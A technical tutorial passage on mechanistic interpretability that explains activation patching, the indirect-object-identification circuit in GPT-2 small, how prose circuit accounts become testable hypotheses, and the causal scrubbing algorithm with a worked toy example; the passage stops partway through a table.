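# Turning prose accounts of neural network circuits into hypotheses that can be tested causally

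## What a circuit account is and how interventions test it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network computes its output, by examining its internal values as well as its inputs and outputs. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compare this work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Much of the field deals with circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, produces a given behaviour, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence. Researchers mostly describe what the parts of a circuit do in ordinary prose. To test whether a description is true, they have to intervene on the network while it runs, so they must specify more exactly than the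 prose does which internal values to change, what to change them to, and what should then happen to the output.

### How a transformer passes information

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, by looking the token up in a table. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The running vector at each token's position is the residual stream, and every component in every layer works on it in the same way: it reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

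$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer, Attn is the attention sublayer and MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the sublayer that follows it. Because each component only adds, the final vector is the original token vector plus everything the components wrote along the way. This is a large part of why circuit research is possible at all: it makes sense to ask what one component contributed. (The contributions are not independent, of course. What a late component writes depends on what the earlier ones wrote.)

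Attention moves information between positions. Each attention sublayer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. It then adds a transformed version of that average to the stream at the query's position. Roughly, the queries and keys determine which positions a head takes information from, and the values determine what information it moves. The MLP sublayer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (these are the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the stream.

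After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The logit difference, one token's logit minus another's, determines the odds the model gives the first token over the second.

An activation is any value the network computes on the way from tokens to logits, such as a head's output, a neuron's value, or the whole residual stream at one position. Activations depend on the input, while the weights are fixed after training.

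### A circuit, and a prose account of one

A circuit is a subgraph of a network's full computational graph, which has components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about what should count as a node. Attention heads and MLPs are common choices.

The best-known example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI with 12 layers of 12 heads each, on unfinished prompts, for example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". This one should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, and the task is known as indirect object identification, or IOI. The model is good at it. Over 100,000 examples the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong name by 3.56 on average, and the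 model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues attributed most of this performance to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. The core of their account fits into two sentences:

Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has already occurred, and S-Inhibition Heads use that signal to steer the Name Mover Heads' attention away from "John". The Name Mover Heads therefore attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

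(The S stands for "subject".) This is a prose account, a description in ordinary language of what a circuit's parts do and how they combine. It is a much stronger claim than the list of 26 heads, which could be correct even if every role in the account were wrong.

### Why watching is weaker than changing

Looking at activations is not enough to test an account, because heads with similar attention patterns can have opposite effects on the output. Wang and colleagues found that the Name Mover Heads place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, as the account predicts. But the same circuit contains two Negative Name Mover Heads, which attend to names just as the Name Movers do and then write in the opposite direction, lowering the score of the name they attend to. Someone who saw only the attention patterns could easily have put all of these heads in one class. Replacing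 a head's output exposed the difference, because the model got worse at the task when the head was a Name Mover and better when it was a Negative Name Mover.

A more elaborate way to observe a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, yet the pond does not represent the word in any interesting sense.

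Their alternative comes from the philosophy of science, where interventionists hold that X is a direct cause of Y if some change to X would change Y with everything else held fixed. Neuroscientists can only approximate that experiment in a brain, but in a neural network, a researcher can run the same input twice, overwrite a single activation the second time, and attribute any change in the output to that edit.

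### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest such edit is ablation, which means removing an activation and seeing what stops working. Another value has to replace the activation. Researchers have used zeros, averages and activations from other inputs, and the choice affects the result.

One activation can carry many kinds of information at once, and ablation does not distinguish between them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations encode that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component will do damage if the component matters for *any* of these. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces an activation computed on one input with the same activation computed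 on another, which tests only the information that differs between the two inputs. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" traces information about the landmark, while using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence traces information about the language.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs of the model. For the name task, the runs are as follows.

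1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", and store the output of every head. The right answer is "Mary".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, identical except that the second "John" is now "Mary". The right answer becomes "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one chosen head with its stored value from the clean run.

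In each run, record the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The effect of the patch is the share of the gap that it closes:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In a made-up example, the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run −1.4, so the effect is 2.1/7, or 0.3. Restoring that single head has moved the model 30% of the way back to its original answer. An effect of 0 would mean the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 would mean it fully restored the clean answer.

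Zhang and Nanda repeated the third run for each of the 144 heads, using 500 prompts, and flagged every head whose effect lay at least two standard deviations from the average. Every head they flagged belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described, but the sweep missed many of the circuit's other heads. With the logit difference as the measure, it found three of the four S-Inhibition Heads and only one of the three main Name Mover Heads. Zhang and Nanda concluded that finding the full circuit also takes extensive manual inspection and path patching, a finer version of the method that replaces an activation only along chosen connections.

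A second limit, which matters more here, is that an effect of 0.3 means the head carries something relevant but doesn't identify what it carries. Swapping the second name changes both which name is the right answer and where in the sentence that answer first appears. So a head that passes on the identity of the repeated name and a head that passes on only its position could both score 0.3.

### Finding a circuit and explaining it

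Building a circuit account involves localisation, which means finding the components and connections that matter for a behaviour, and explanation, which means working out what each of them does. Wang and colleagues did both at every step. They traced which heads affected the ones they had already found, then studied the new heads' attention patterns and designed experiments to suit each suspected role.

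Software can now do much of the work of finding a circuit. An early method, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards through the graph, patching one connection at a time and discarding those that barely change the result. A faster method, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection from two forward passes and one backward pass. *CircuitKIT* (2026) gathers thirteen such algorithms into one library.

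The second job has changed less. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes it as still largely manual and hard to scale, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) adds that earlier analyses typically took a great deal of time and more than one researcher. Language model agents have begun to do some of this work. Whether people or agents do it, the result is usually a sentence or two of prose about each component or group of components.

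Automated localisation can also give different answers depending on its settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran automated circuit discovery on GPT-2 small and the name task under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations, and used a fixed rule to turn the resulting circuits into short statements about where the behaviour is located and how widely it is spread. Only 7,561 combinations produced a statement, and two of these statements picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement located the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common located it in the late layers. Some of the disagreement was only about circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and kept only the layers in each statement, the disagreement rate fell to 27%. That is still a lot of disagreement about something as basic as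 where in the model the behaviour happens, though the result comes from one small model and one task.

### One sentence, several experiments

Those disagreements are about where the circuit is. A different kind of problem arises when everyone tries to test the same prose account.

Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy example in which two correctly run activation patching experiments lead to opposite conclusions about the same attention head. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" because a head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". One researcher runs the model on "Nobel Peace" and overwrites the head's output with its output on random words. The model no longer predicts "Prize", so the researcher concludes that the head matters. A second researcher runs the model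 on random words and inserts the head's output from "Nobel Peace". This has no effect, because the neuron responds only when "Peace" is also present. The second experiment alone would suggest that the head is irrelevant, even though the account is true.

In other circuits, either of two components is enough by itself, so removing one changes nothing, while restoring one brings the behaviour back. Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, where Backup Name Mover Heads take over the copying when the regular Name Mover Heads are removed. Removing only the regular heads will therefore understate what they normally do.

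The way a researcher corrupts the prompt can also reverse a result. According to Wang and colleagues, head 0.10 (layer 0, head 10) helps with the name task by signalling that a name has occurred twice. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second name by either swapping it for the other name or adding random noise to its vector. Head 0.10 appeared to harm performance when they added noise, but not when they swapped the name. They suspect that the noise pushed the model outside its normal range of operation and broke the head's usual behaviour. The attention patterns fit that explanation, though they call their evidence tentative.

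Some experiments cannot detect the mechanism they are meant to test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives an example from a model that completes code. The two prompts in each test pair used the same variable name, so patching between them could never reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name. Someone who took the missing effect as evidence against copying would have rejected a true claim.

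*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that each was partly right and that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. A sentence such as "this head copies the name" does not specify the direction of the swap, the prompts, the kind of corruption or the measure of success. Anyone testing it has to choose all of these, so two people can choose differently, reach opposite conclusions and both fairly claim to have tested the same sentence.

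## What a sentence about a circuit must specify before it can be tested

The obvious remedy is to write those choices down before running the experiment. A formal hypothesis restates a prose account so that it fixes which interventions should change the output and which should not. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, build one from three parts: the network's own computational graph, a much smaller interpretation graph that a person can read, and a correspondence that maps each node of the small graph to a part of the network. That covers the mechanism. A test also needs inputs, a measure and some idea of what failure would look like, so the full list is longer:

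1. the behaviour, how to measure it, and the inputs on which it occurs
2. the network units involved
3. the value that each unit carries
4. the paths along which units pass those values on
5. the parts that do not matter, and what may replace their activations
6. the output to expect after each intervention
7. the result that would refute the claim

The sentence "the S-inhibition heads tell the name movers to avoid the repeated name" is a fair summary of the middle of the IOI circuit, but it does not specify most of the items on this list.

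### The circuit behind the sentence

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Every prompt introduces two names joined by "and", then repeats one of them as the person who gives or says something. The algorithm they attribute to GPT-2 small has three steps: find the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", these steps are divided among the 26 heads as follows.

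| Class | Heads | Role in the account |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal the repetition |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token just after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that copied information to produce the same repetition signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, read the signal from the second "John" and pass it to the Name Movers |
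| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when a researcher disables the Name Movers |

### Filling in the list

The hypothesis must also specify the behaviour it explains, because GPT-2 small's accuracy on the name task depends on the prompts and the scoring. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3% by comparing the two names only with each other. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, took the model's top choice from the whole vocabulary and counted 92% of answers as correct. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. An explanation of why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" does not have to explain why it prefers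 "Mary" to "him", so the hypothesis must state which answers are being compared. It must also specify the prompts that supply the replacement activations because, as Mueller and colleagues point out, replacing a name with a random one turns the task into choosing the right name over a random name. For the sentence here, the behaviour will be the average logit difference between the two names on prompts from Wang and colleagues' templates, which is what they measured.

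The units are the outputs of heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 at the last token. The prose doesn't specify whether to swap all four together or one at a time.

Stating what each unit carries is harder than it looks. In the scheme of Chan and colleagues, the correspondence matches a node of the interpretation graph to a part of the network but does not specify how the activations encode the node's value. They therefore test a weaker claim, in which naming a value only sorts the inputs into groups. If four heads carry the fact that the repeated name came first, then all prompts with that property form one group, and swapping the heads' outputs between prompts in the group should not hurt the model's performance.

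Paraphrases of this circuit differ most in the path they describe. Wang and colleagues describe the S-Inhibition Heads as writing to the Name Movers' queries, which changes where the Name Movers attend. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* describes the S-Inhibition Heads as suppressing the wrong answer, without specifying a path. In a description reproduced in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, GPT-5 says they suppress the logit of the repeated name and doesn't mention attention. Read literally, that is a different circuit from the one Wang and colleagues describe, and path patching can distinguish the two. When Wang and colleagues patched each head's direct path to the logits, only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect. When they patched paths into the Name Movers' queries, the four S-Inhibition Heads stood out.

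A sentence about a circuit must also specify how to treat the parts of the network it leaves out. Chan and colleagues note that "this doesn't matter" usually means that an activation carries no information about the particular input that the behaviour depends on, and rarely that the network never uses the activation. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with their average over similar sentences containing three different names, because an average over the original prompts would have preserved the fact that some name occurs twice. They also left the MLPs running. Knocking out any single MLP after the first layer did little damage, but knocking out all of them together brought the logit difference down to −1.1. The MLPs are therefore relevant to the circuit although they are not part of it, and a formal version of the account must include the assumption that they keep running.

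### Two readings of "the repeated name"

The predictions depend on whether the heads pass on the repeated name's identity ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid the second of the two names"). *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) summarises the signal as "do not attend to this position / this token identity", but an experimenter has to choose between the two.

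On any single prompt the two readings agree. This pair separates them:

- Original: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Donor: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The test runs the model on the original prompt but replaces the outputs of the four S-Inhibition Heads with their outputs on the donor prompt. If the heads carry identity, they carry "John" on both prompts, and the model should still answer "Mary". If they carry position, the replaced outputs point to the first name, which is "Mary" in the original, so the Name Movers should avoid that name and copy "John".

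Wang and colleagues ran this swap and four others across their dataset. The donor prompts below illustrate each type, and the logit differences are averages over that dataset.

| Donor prompt | Position | Identity | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no swap) | original | original | 3.55 |
| When Anna and Tom went…, Tom gave… | original | unrelated | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary went…, Mary gave… | original | reversed | 1.77 |
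| When John and Mary went…, John gave… | reversed | original | −0.99 |
| When Tom and Anna went…, Tom gave… | reversed | unrelated | −1.96 |
| When Mary and John went…, Mary gave… | reversed | reversed | −3.16 |

Reversing the position alone was enough to make the model prefer the wrong name, which rules out the claim that the heads carry only identity. But changing the names while keeping the position cost about a third of the logit difference, so they don't carry only position either. Wang and colleagues summarised the results with a linear fit,

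$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

where each variable is 1 if the signal is the original one and −1 if reversed, and $S_{tok}$ is 0 for unrelated names. Position counts for more than twice as much as identity. The prose sentence is compatible with every row of the table.

"Position" also needed a more precise definition. Wang and colleagues expected the signal to encode the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but left the question open. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) decomposed the activations of the earlier layers that feed the S-Inhibition Heads into sums of a few learned features. These features suggested that the signal depends on whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and". To check, they replaced the names and added filler text at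 the start and between the two occurrences, while keeping the repeated name on the same side of "and". Patching from these prompts preserved 93% of the logit difference, relative to setting the same activations to zero. Patching from prompts that differed only in replacing "and" with "alongside" preserved 43%. In all 15 of the original templates, the second name is also the name after "and", so no swap among those prompts could have shown that the side of "and" matters.

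The verb must also be precise, because different operations can have the same result. Kissane and colleagues traced one path in detail, from S-Inhibition Head 8.6 to Name Mover 9.9. When the repeated name came second, the signal lowered attention to it, as the name "inhibition" suggests. When the repeated name came first, the signal instead raised attention to the other name. Both changes favor the other name over the repeated one.

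Mueller and colleagues went furthest towards predicting an output for every intervention. They repeated the swaps on their own prompts and fitted a similar formula, $0.048 + 2.005\,P + 0.768\,T$, where $P$ and $T$ are the position and identity signals. It gives 2.82 with no swap, 1.29 with identity reversed, −1.19 with position reversed and −2.73 with both reversed. They fitted the coefficients to the same kind of swap, so these averages can't be used to test the formula. They tested it by checking whether swapping only some of the heads could change one signal without the other. Their best division assigned position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and identity to head 8.10.

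I would not rely much on that division. The mean squared error for identity was 2.82, a typical error of about 1.7 logits, when reversing identity should move the output by only 1.5. Some of that error must be ordinary variation between prompts, because the formula gives one number per condition. Head 7.9 alone did just as well as head 8.10. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes a single component of head 8.10 whose effect depends on which name comes first, so that head seems to carry position as well. Mueller and colleagues got better results when they looked for each signal in parts of the heads' outputs.

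A claim about a circuit must also specify what result would refute it. A hypothesis that allows only identity predicts a positive number in the position-reversing swap, so the negative number clearly refuted it. A missing effect is weaker evidence. Eftekharizadeh (2026) argues in *What Would Falsify It?* that it supports only the verdict "not established" for the intervention tested, because the information might travel by a path that the experiment didn't touch. Researchers seldom specify either kind of result in advance. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked ten hand-picked interpretability papers and found no falsifiability test in any of them, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Their verdict seems harsh on Wang and colleagues, whose paper was among the ten and reported that their circuit failed the hardest of their own completeness tests.

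### Location, content, route and algorithm

The same four heads can appear in claims of different strength. The weakest claim is about location, that these heads matter for the name task, and any swap that damages the behaviour supports it. Methods can give different answers even at this level. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that edge attribution patching misses some of the S-Inhibition Heads when it has to keep the circuit small, because each head scores low individually.

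A claim about content also specifies what the heads carry, so testing it requires swaps that change one property and hold the rival property fixed. A location result is easily mistaken for a content result. Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions with a cue naming a wrong option, then looked for a trace of that cue when the models later explained their answers. In one model, a direction in the activations recovered the cue almost perfectly, and intervening on it had the largest effect in the study. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect, so most of the effect had little to do with which option the cue named.

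A route claim specifies which later components use the information, and through which of their inputs. This is usually a further step but can stand alone, so the ordering from weak to strong is rough. For example, Chan and colleagues give a hypothesis about induction heads that specifies only that one connection is unimportant, not what the others carry.

An algorithm claim is the strongest, because it says how all the values combine into the output. Wang and colleagues describe the name task in two ways: output the name that isn't the subject of the last clause, or remove the duplicated names and output what remains. These rules always agree on their main dataset, but they differ when an extra sentence repeats the other name as well, as in "Anna and Tom went to the office. Anna was tired. Tom gave a ring to". The subject rule still gives "Anna", while the duplicate rule leaves no name. On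 prompts like this, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The subject rule can't account for such a large increase in errors, and the duplicate rule alone can't account for how often the model was still right. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) offers a partial explanation: some S-Inhibition Heads can attend to both repeated names, but 7.3 and 7.9 still attend mostly to the subject.

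### What the translation drops and what it adds

Some of the phrases below come from the example sentence and others from fuller accounts of the circuit.

| Prose phrase | Formal choices | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| "the S-inhibition heads" | Swap four heads together, separately, or only parts of their outputs | A joint swap cannot show which head carries what |
| "tell the name movers" | Patch only the path into their queries, or every path | Patching every path would also count a direct effect on the logits as support |
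| "avoid" | Less attention to one name, or more to the other | The output can be right while the stated mechanism is wrong |
| "the repeated name" | Its identity, its place in the order, or its side of "and" | Each choice permits different swaps |
| "a greater effect" | A coefficient, a threshold, or nothing | Without a number, a weak signal and a strong one look alike |
| "might help the model hedge" | No intervention corresponds to "might" or to the purpose | The phrase disappears |

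The last row is a guess by Wang and colleagues about why the Negative Name Movers exist. Their hedge helps readers judge how much to trust the guess, but a graph cannot record it. A statement of purpose sometimes contains a testable claim, but the dataset may not allow the test. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* says that the S-Inhibition Heads stop the Name Movers from picking the subject based on its closeness to the verb. In every original template, the repeated name comes directly before a verb, so these prompts cannot show whether closeness plays any role.

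The claims that a reading adds to the prose sentence are easier to overlook. Under the position reading, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is equivalent, for these four heads, to "While Anna and Tom were commuting to the office, Tom gave a ring to". The prose sentence does not imply this equivalence, but a test can fail because the equivalence is false.

Combining signals from different prompts also assumes that the signals act independently. Here, reversing identity alone lowered the logit difference by 1.78, and reversing position alone lowered it by 4.54. If these effects add up, reversing both should give a logit difference of −2.77. The observed value was −3.16, which is fairly close. In a circuit where the signals interacted more strongly, a formal hypothesis with two independent variables would fail even if the prose correctly described what the heads carry.

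Finally, the sentence doesn't state which inputs it covers, although the formal version holds for only one distribution. *Talking Heads* reports that on ordinary web text the same inhibition heads are active mainly where repetition would be a mistake, such as in lists, where they attend from a comma to the items already mentioned. "The repeated name" may therefore be too narrow a description of what these heads respond to, and experiments that use only the 15 templates could not show this.

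## How causal scrubbing derives a test from a hypothesis

Wang and colleagues designed their five swaps for the S-Inhibition Heads by hand, and another team could reasonably have chosen a different five. Causal scrubbing leaves researchers much less choice. They write down a formal hypothesis, and an algorithm works out which swaps the hypothesis allows, makes them at random and measures how well the model still performs. Chan and colleagues, who worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published the method in 2022 in a long write-up and a shorter online post, *Causal Scrubbing*. Barez and colleagues still count it as one of two popular ways to check a circuit causally.

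### The three parts of a hypothesis

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about why a function $f$ has the average it does over a dataset. The researcher chooses the dataset and $f$, which turns each input into a number. Usually $f$ runs the model and returns its loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer was, so every item in the dataset includes the correct answer. The researcher can study a narrower behaviour by narrowing the dataset. To study how a model continues repeated text, for instance, they could keep only prompts that contain token A followed by token B and then end with A again.

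The hypothesis itself is a triple $(G, I, c)$, made up of the computational graph, interpretation graph and correspondence introduced earlier. Two of them have to meet conditions:

- $G$ must give the same result as $f$ on every input in the dataset, but its layout can differ from the network's.
- $c$ must send each node of $I$ to its own node of $G$, and wherever $I$ has an edge, $G$ must have an edge between the matching nodes. It also pairs input with input and output with output.

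Anything in $G$ that has no counterpart in $I$ is, according to the hypothesis, unimportant for the behaviour.

A toy model, simplified from a Redwood Research example, illustrates this. The input is two digits, $z_1$ and $z_2$, drawn independently from 0 to 9, so there are 100 equally likely inputs. The correct answer is "true" if at least one digit is above 3, and the model always gets it right. Activation A records whether $z_1$ is above 3, B records whether $z_2$ is, and D combines them with a logical OR. The output node compares D with the correct answer and returns 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

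The true hypothesis gives A, B and D these meanings. A false one, which I'll call the z1-only hypothesis, is that the model uses only the first digit. Its interpretation graph has counterparts for A and D, both meaning "$z_1$ is above 3", and none for B.

### Which swaps a hypothesis allows

Redwood Research describes a hypothesis as an "intervention blacklist", meaning that it rules out certain activation swaps and the test may make any others. If the hypothesis assigns a meaning to an activation, the test can replace that activation with its value on any other input for which the meaning is the same. If the activation is unimportant under the hypothesis, the test can use its value on any input.

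Suppose the model is running on (7, 2). Under both hypotheses, A can take its value from any of the 60 inputs whose first digit is above 3. The true hypothesis also restricts B to the 40 inputs whose second digit is 3 or less, while the z1-only hypothesis lets B take its value from any of the 100 inputs.

A hypothesis risks failing the test mainly through what it treats as irrelevant. Claiming only that the whole input matters to the whole model rules out every swap that could hurt performance, so this hypothesis gets a perfect score without explaining anything. Adding detail usually allows more swaps, because each new node in $I$ divides the computation into parts that can run on different inputs. Prose accounts of circuits mostly describe what the important parts do, but the test depends heavily on what they leave out.

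These conditions are hard for real circuits to meet. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* studied small models that OpenAI researchers had trained with most weights at zero to make their circuits easier to read. Even in these models, activations that supposedly had the same meaning could be swapped for one another on only some tasks. Replacing the supposedly irrelevant parts with values from random inputs also hurt performance much more than replacing them with averages.

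The matching rule also requires two inputs to agree exactly on the claimed value. If a component encodes a continuous quantity, such as the proportion of open brackets in a string, an input with a value of 0.50 can't be swapped with one at 0.51. Redwood Research experimented with a looser version that gives each swap its own probability, but had not settled how to combine hypotheses in it. The dataset also has to contain enough matching inputs. If a hypothesis permits swaps only between texts with a particular first name at three particular positions, the dataset may contain just one such text, and swapping it with itself tests nothing.

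### The algorithm

Causal scrubbing makes as many of the allowed swaps as it can in a single run. It starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset.
2. Take the output node and find its parents in $G$, meaning the nodes it reads from.
3. For each important parent, draw a new input on which the parent's counterpart in $I$ has the same value as on the reference. Then treat that parent in the same way, with the new input as its reference.
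4. For the unimportant parents, draw any input and use their ordinary activations on it.
5. Once all the parents have values, compute the node from them.

The process stops at the input node, which simply returns whichever input the algorithm has drawn for it. In pseudocode, with `meaning(parent, x)` for the value of the parent's counterpart in $I$ on input `x`:

```
scrub(node, ref):
    if node is the input node:
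        return ref
    other = random input from the dataset
    for each parent of node in G:
        if the edge parent -> node has a counterpart in I:
            new = random input x where
                  meaning(parent, x) == meaning(parent, ref)
            value[parent] = scrub(parent, new)
        else:
            value[parent] = activation of parent on other
    return node computed from value

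result = average of scrub(output node, ref) over many random ref
```

In one run under the true hypothesis, the reference input is (7, 2), so the correct answer is "true". The output node reads D, and D's meaning is also true on (7, 2), so the algorithm draws another input with that property, say (1, 8). D reads A and B. The first digit of (1, 8) is not above 3, so the algorithm draws another such input for A, say (3, 5). The second digit is above 3, so it draws another such input for B, say (0, 6). A is then false and B is true, so D computes "true", which matches the correct answer for (7, 2).

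The model never ran on (7, 2). A would have been true on that input but ended up false. The hypothesis permits this because, in the hypothesis, A affects the output only through D. A test that swapped A alone could not have made this change.

Under the z1-only hypothesis, scrubbing can produce a wrong answer. Suppose the reference input is (2, 8), for which the correct answer is again "true". The algorithm gives A a value from an input with a low first digit, so A is false. The hypothesis treats B as unimportant, so B gets its value from a random input. If that input is (9, 1), B is also false, and D computes "false".

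In step 3, each draw has to match on the *parent's own* value. If the draws for A and B only had to match on D, the node computed from them, A could come from (1, 8) and B from (7, 2). D is true on both inputs, but A is false on the first and B is false on the second, so combining them gives the wrong answer. This would happen in about 8% of the cases where D should be true, and it would lower the true hypothesis's score. The pseudocode in Chan and colleagues' long write-up contains this mistake, but their description in words and the code in the online post are correct.

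Causal scrubbing uses the interpretation graph only to choose inputs, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The algorithm does not intervene on the graph itself or compare the graph's outputs with the model's after a swap.

### A separate input for every path

In the run above, A and B received different inputs, although they would normally share one. Treeification makes this possible by rewriting the model's graph as a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input and of each node along the way. Replacing an activation then means changing the inputs upstream of one copy.

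This matters when one component feeds several others. Suppose an early attention head feeds two later heads, and the hypothesis is that only one of them uses the early head's output. In the original graph, the early head has a single output, so changing it affects both later heads. The tree has two copies of that output, so the algorithm can scramble the copy that supposedly doesn't matter while preserving the meaning of the other.

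The program can visit the tree's paths one at a time through recursion, without building the tree, but it must visit all of them. Redwood Research acknowledges that the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation. GPT-2 small has 24 sublayers (12 attention and 12 MLP), and an interpretation that connected each of them to every later one would contain $2^{24}$ paths, or about 16.8 million. Hypotheses in practice are far smaller. For the most detailed one that Chan and colleagues tested on a small parenthesis-checking model, each run combined up to 51 inputs.

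They also proved that this mixture is the most random one that meets a particular constraint. Inputs can be assigned to the copies in the tree with any correlations between them, but each node of the interpretation graph must have the same joint distribution of parent values that it has on ordinary data. Causal scrubbing samples from the distribution over assignments that meets this constraint with the highest entropy, the standard measure of randomness. This distribution is unique for a finite dataset.

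In the toy example, the constraint at D is that both parents are true 36% of the time, both are false 16% of the time, only the first is true 24% of the time, and only the second is true 24% of the time. Apart from constraints like this, everything is as random as possible. For example, whether the first digit behind A is a 5 or a 9 is unrelated to anything else in the run.

Part of the proof rests on a simple observation. If someone draws an input at random, then replaces it with a random member of the group that shares its claimed value, the result is still an ordinary draw from the dataset. Every individual input in the tree is therefore typical, even though the combination may be one that the model would never meet. (The theorem assumes that the interpretation graph covers the unimportant nodes too, which takes a small trick described below.)

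The test therefore preserves no correlation that is missing from the hypothesis. The score may still not be the lowest possible, because some correlations hurt the model's performance, and breaking them can raise the score.

### Loss recovered

The algorithm produces an average loss for the scrubbed model. To make this easier to read, Chan and colleagues place it on a scale between two reference points:

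$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the model's outputs across inputs. The trivial hypothesis that everything matters gives $L_{\text{model}}$ (100%), and the trivial hypothesis that nothing matters gives $L_{\text{random}}$ (0%).

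For the toy, the loss is simply the error rate. The untouched model makes no errors, so $L_{\text{model}} = 0$.

The baseline takes one more step. Each digit is above 3 with probability 0.6, so the answer is "false" with probability $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ and "true" with probability 0.84. After shuffling, the model's output and the correct answer are independent. They disagree when one is true and the other false, which can happen in two ways:

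$$L_{\text{random}} = 2 \times 0.84 \times 0.16 = 0.2688$$

Under the true hypothesis, every allowed swap preserves the value of D, so the scrubbed model makes no errors either and the score is 100%.

Under the z1-only hypothesis, A keeps its meaning and B comes from a random input. That leaves three cases:

| Reference input | Probability | Chance of an error | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ above 3 | 0.60 | 0, because A alone makes D true | 0 |
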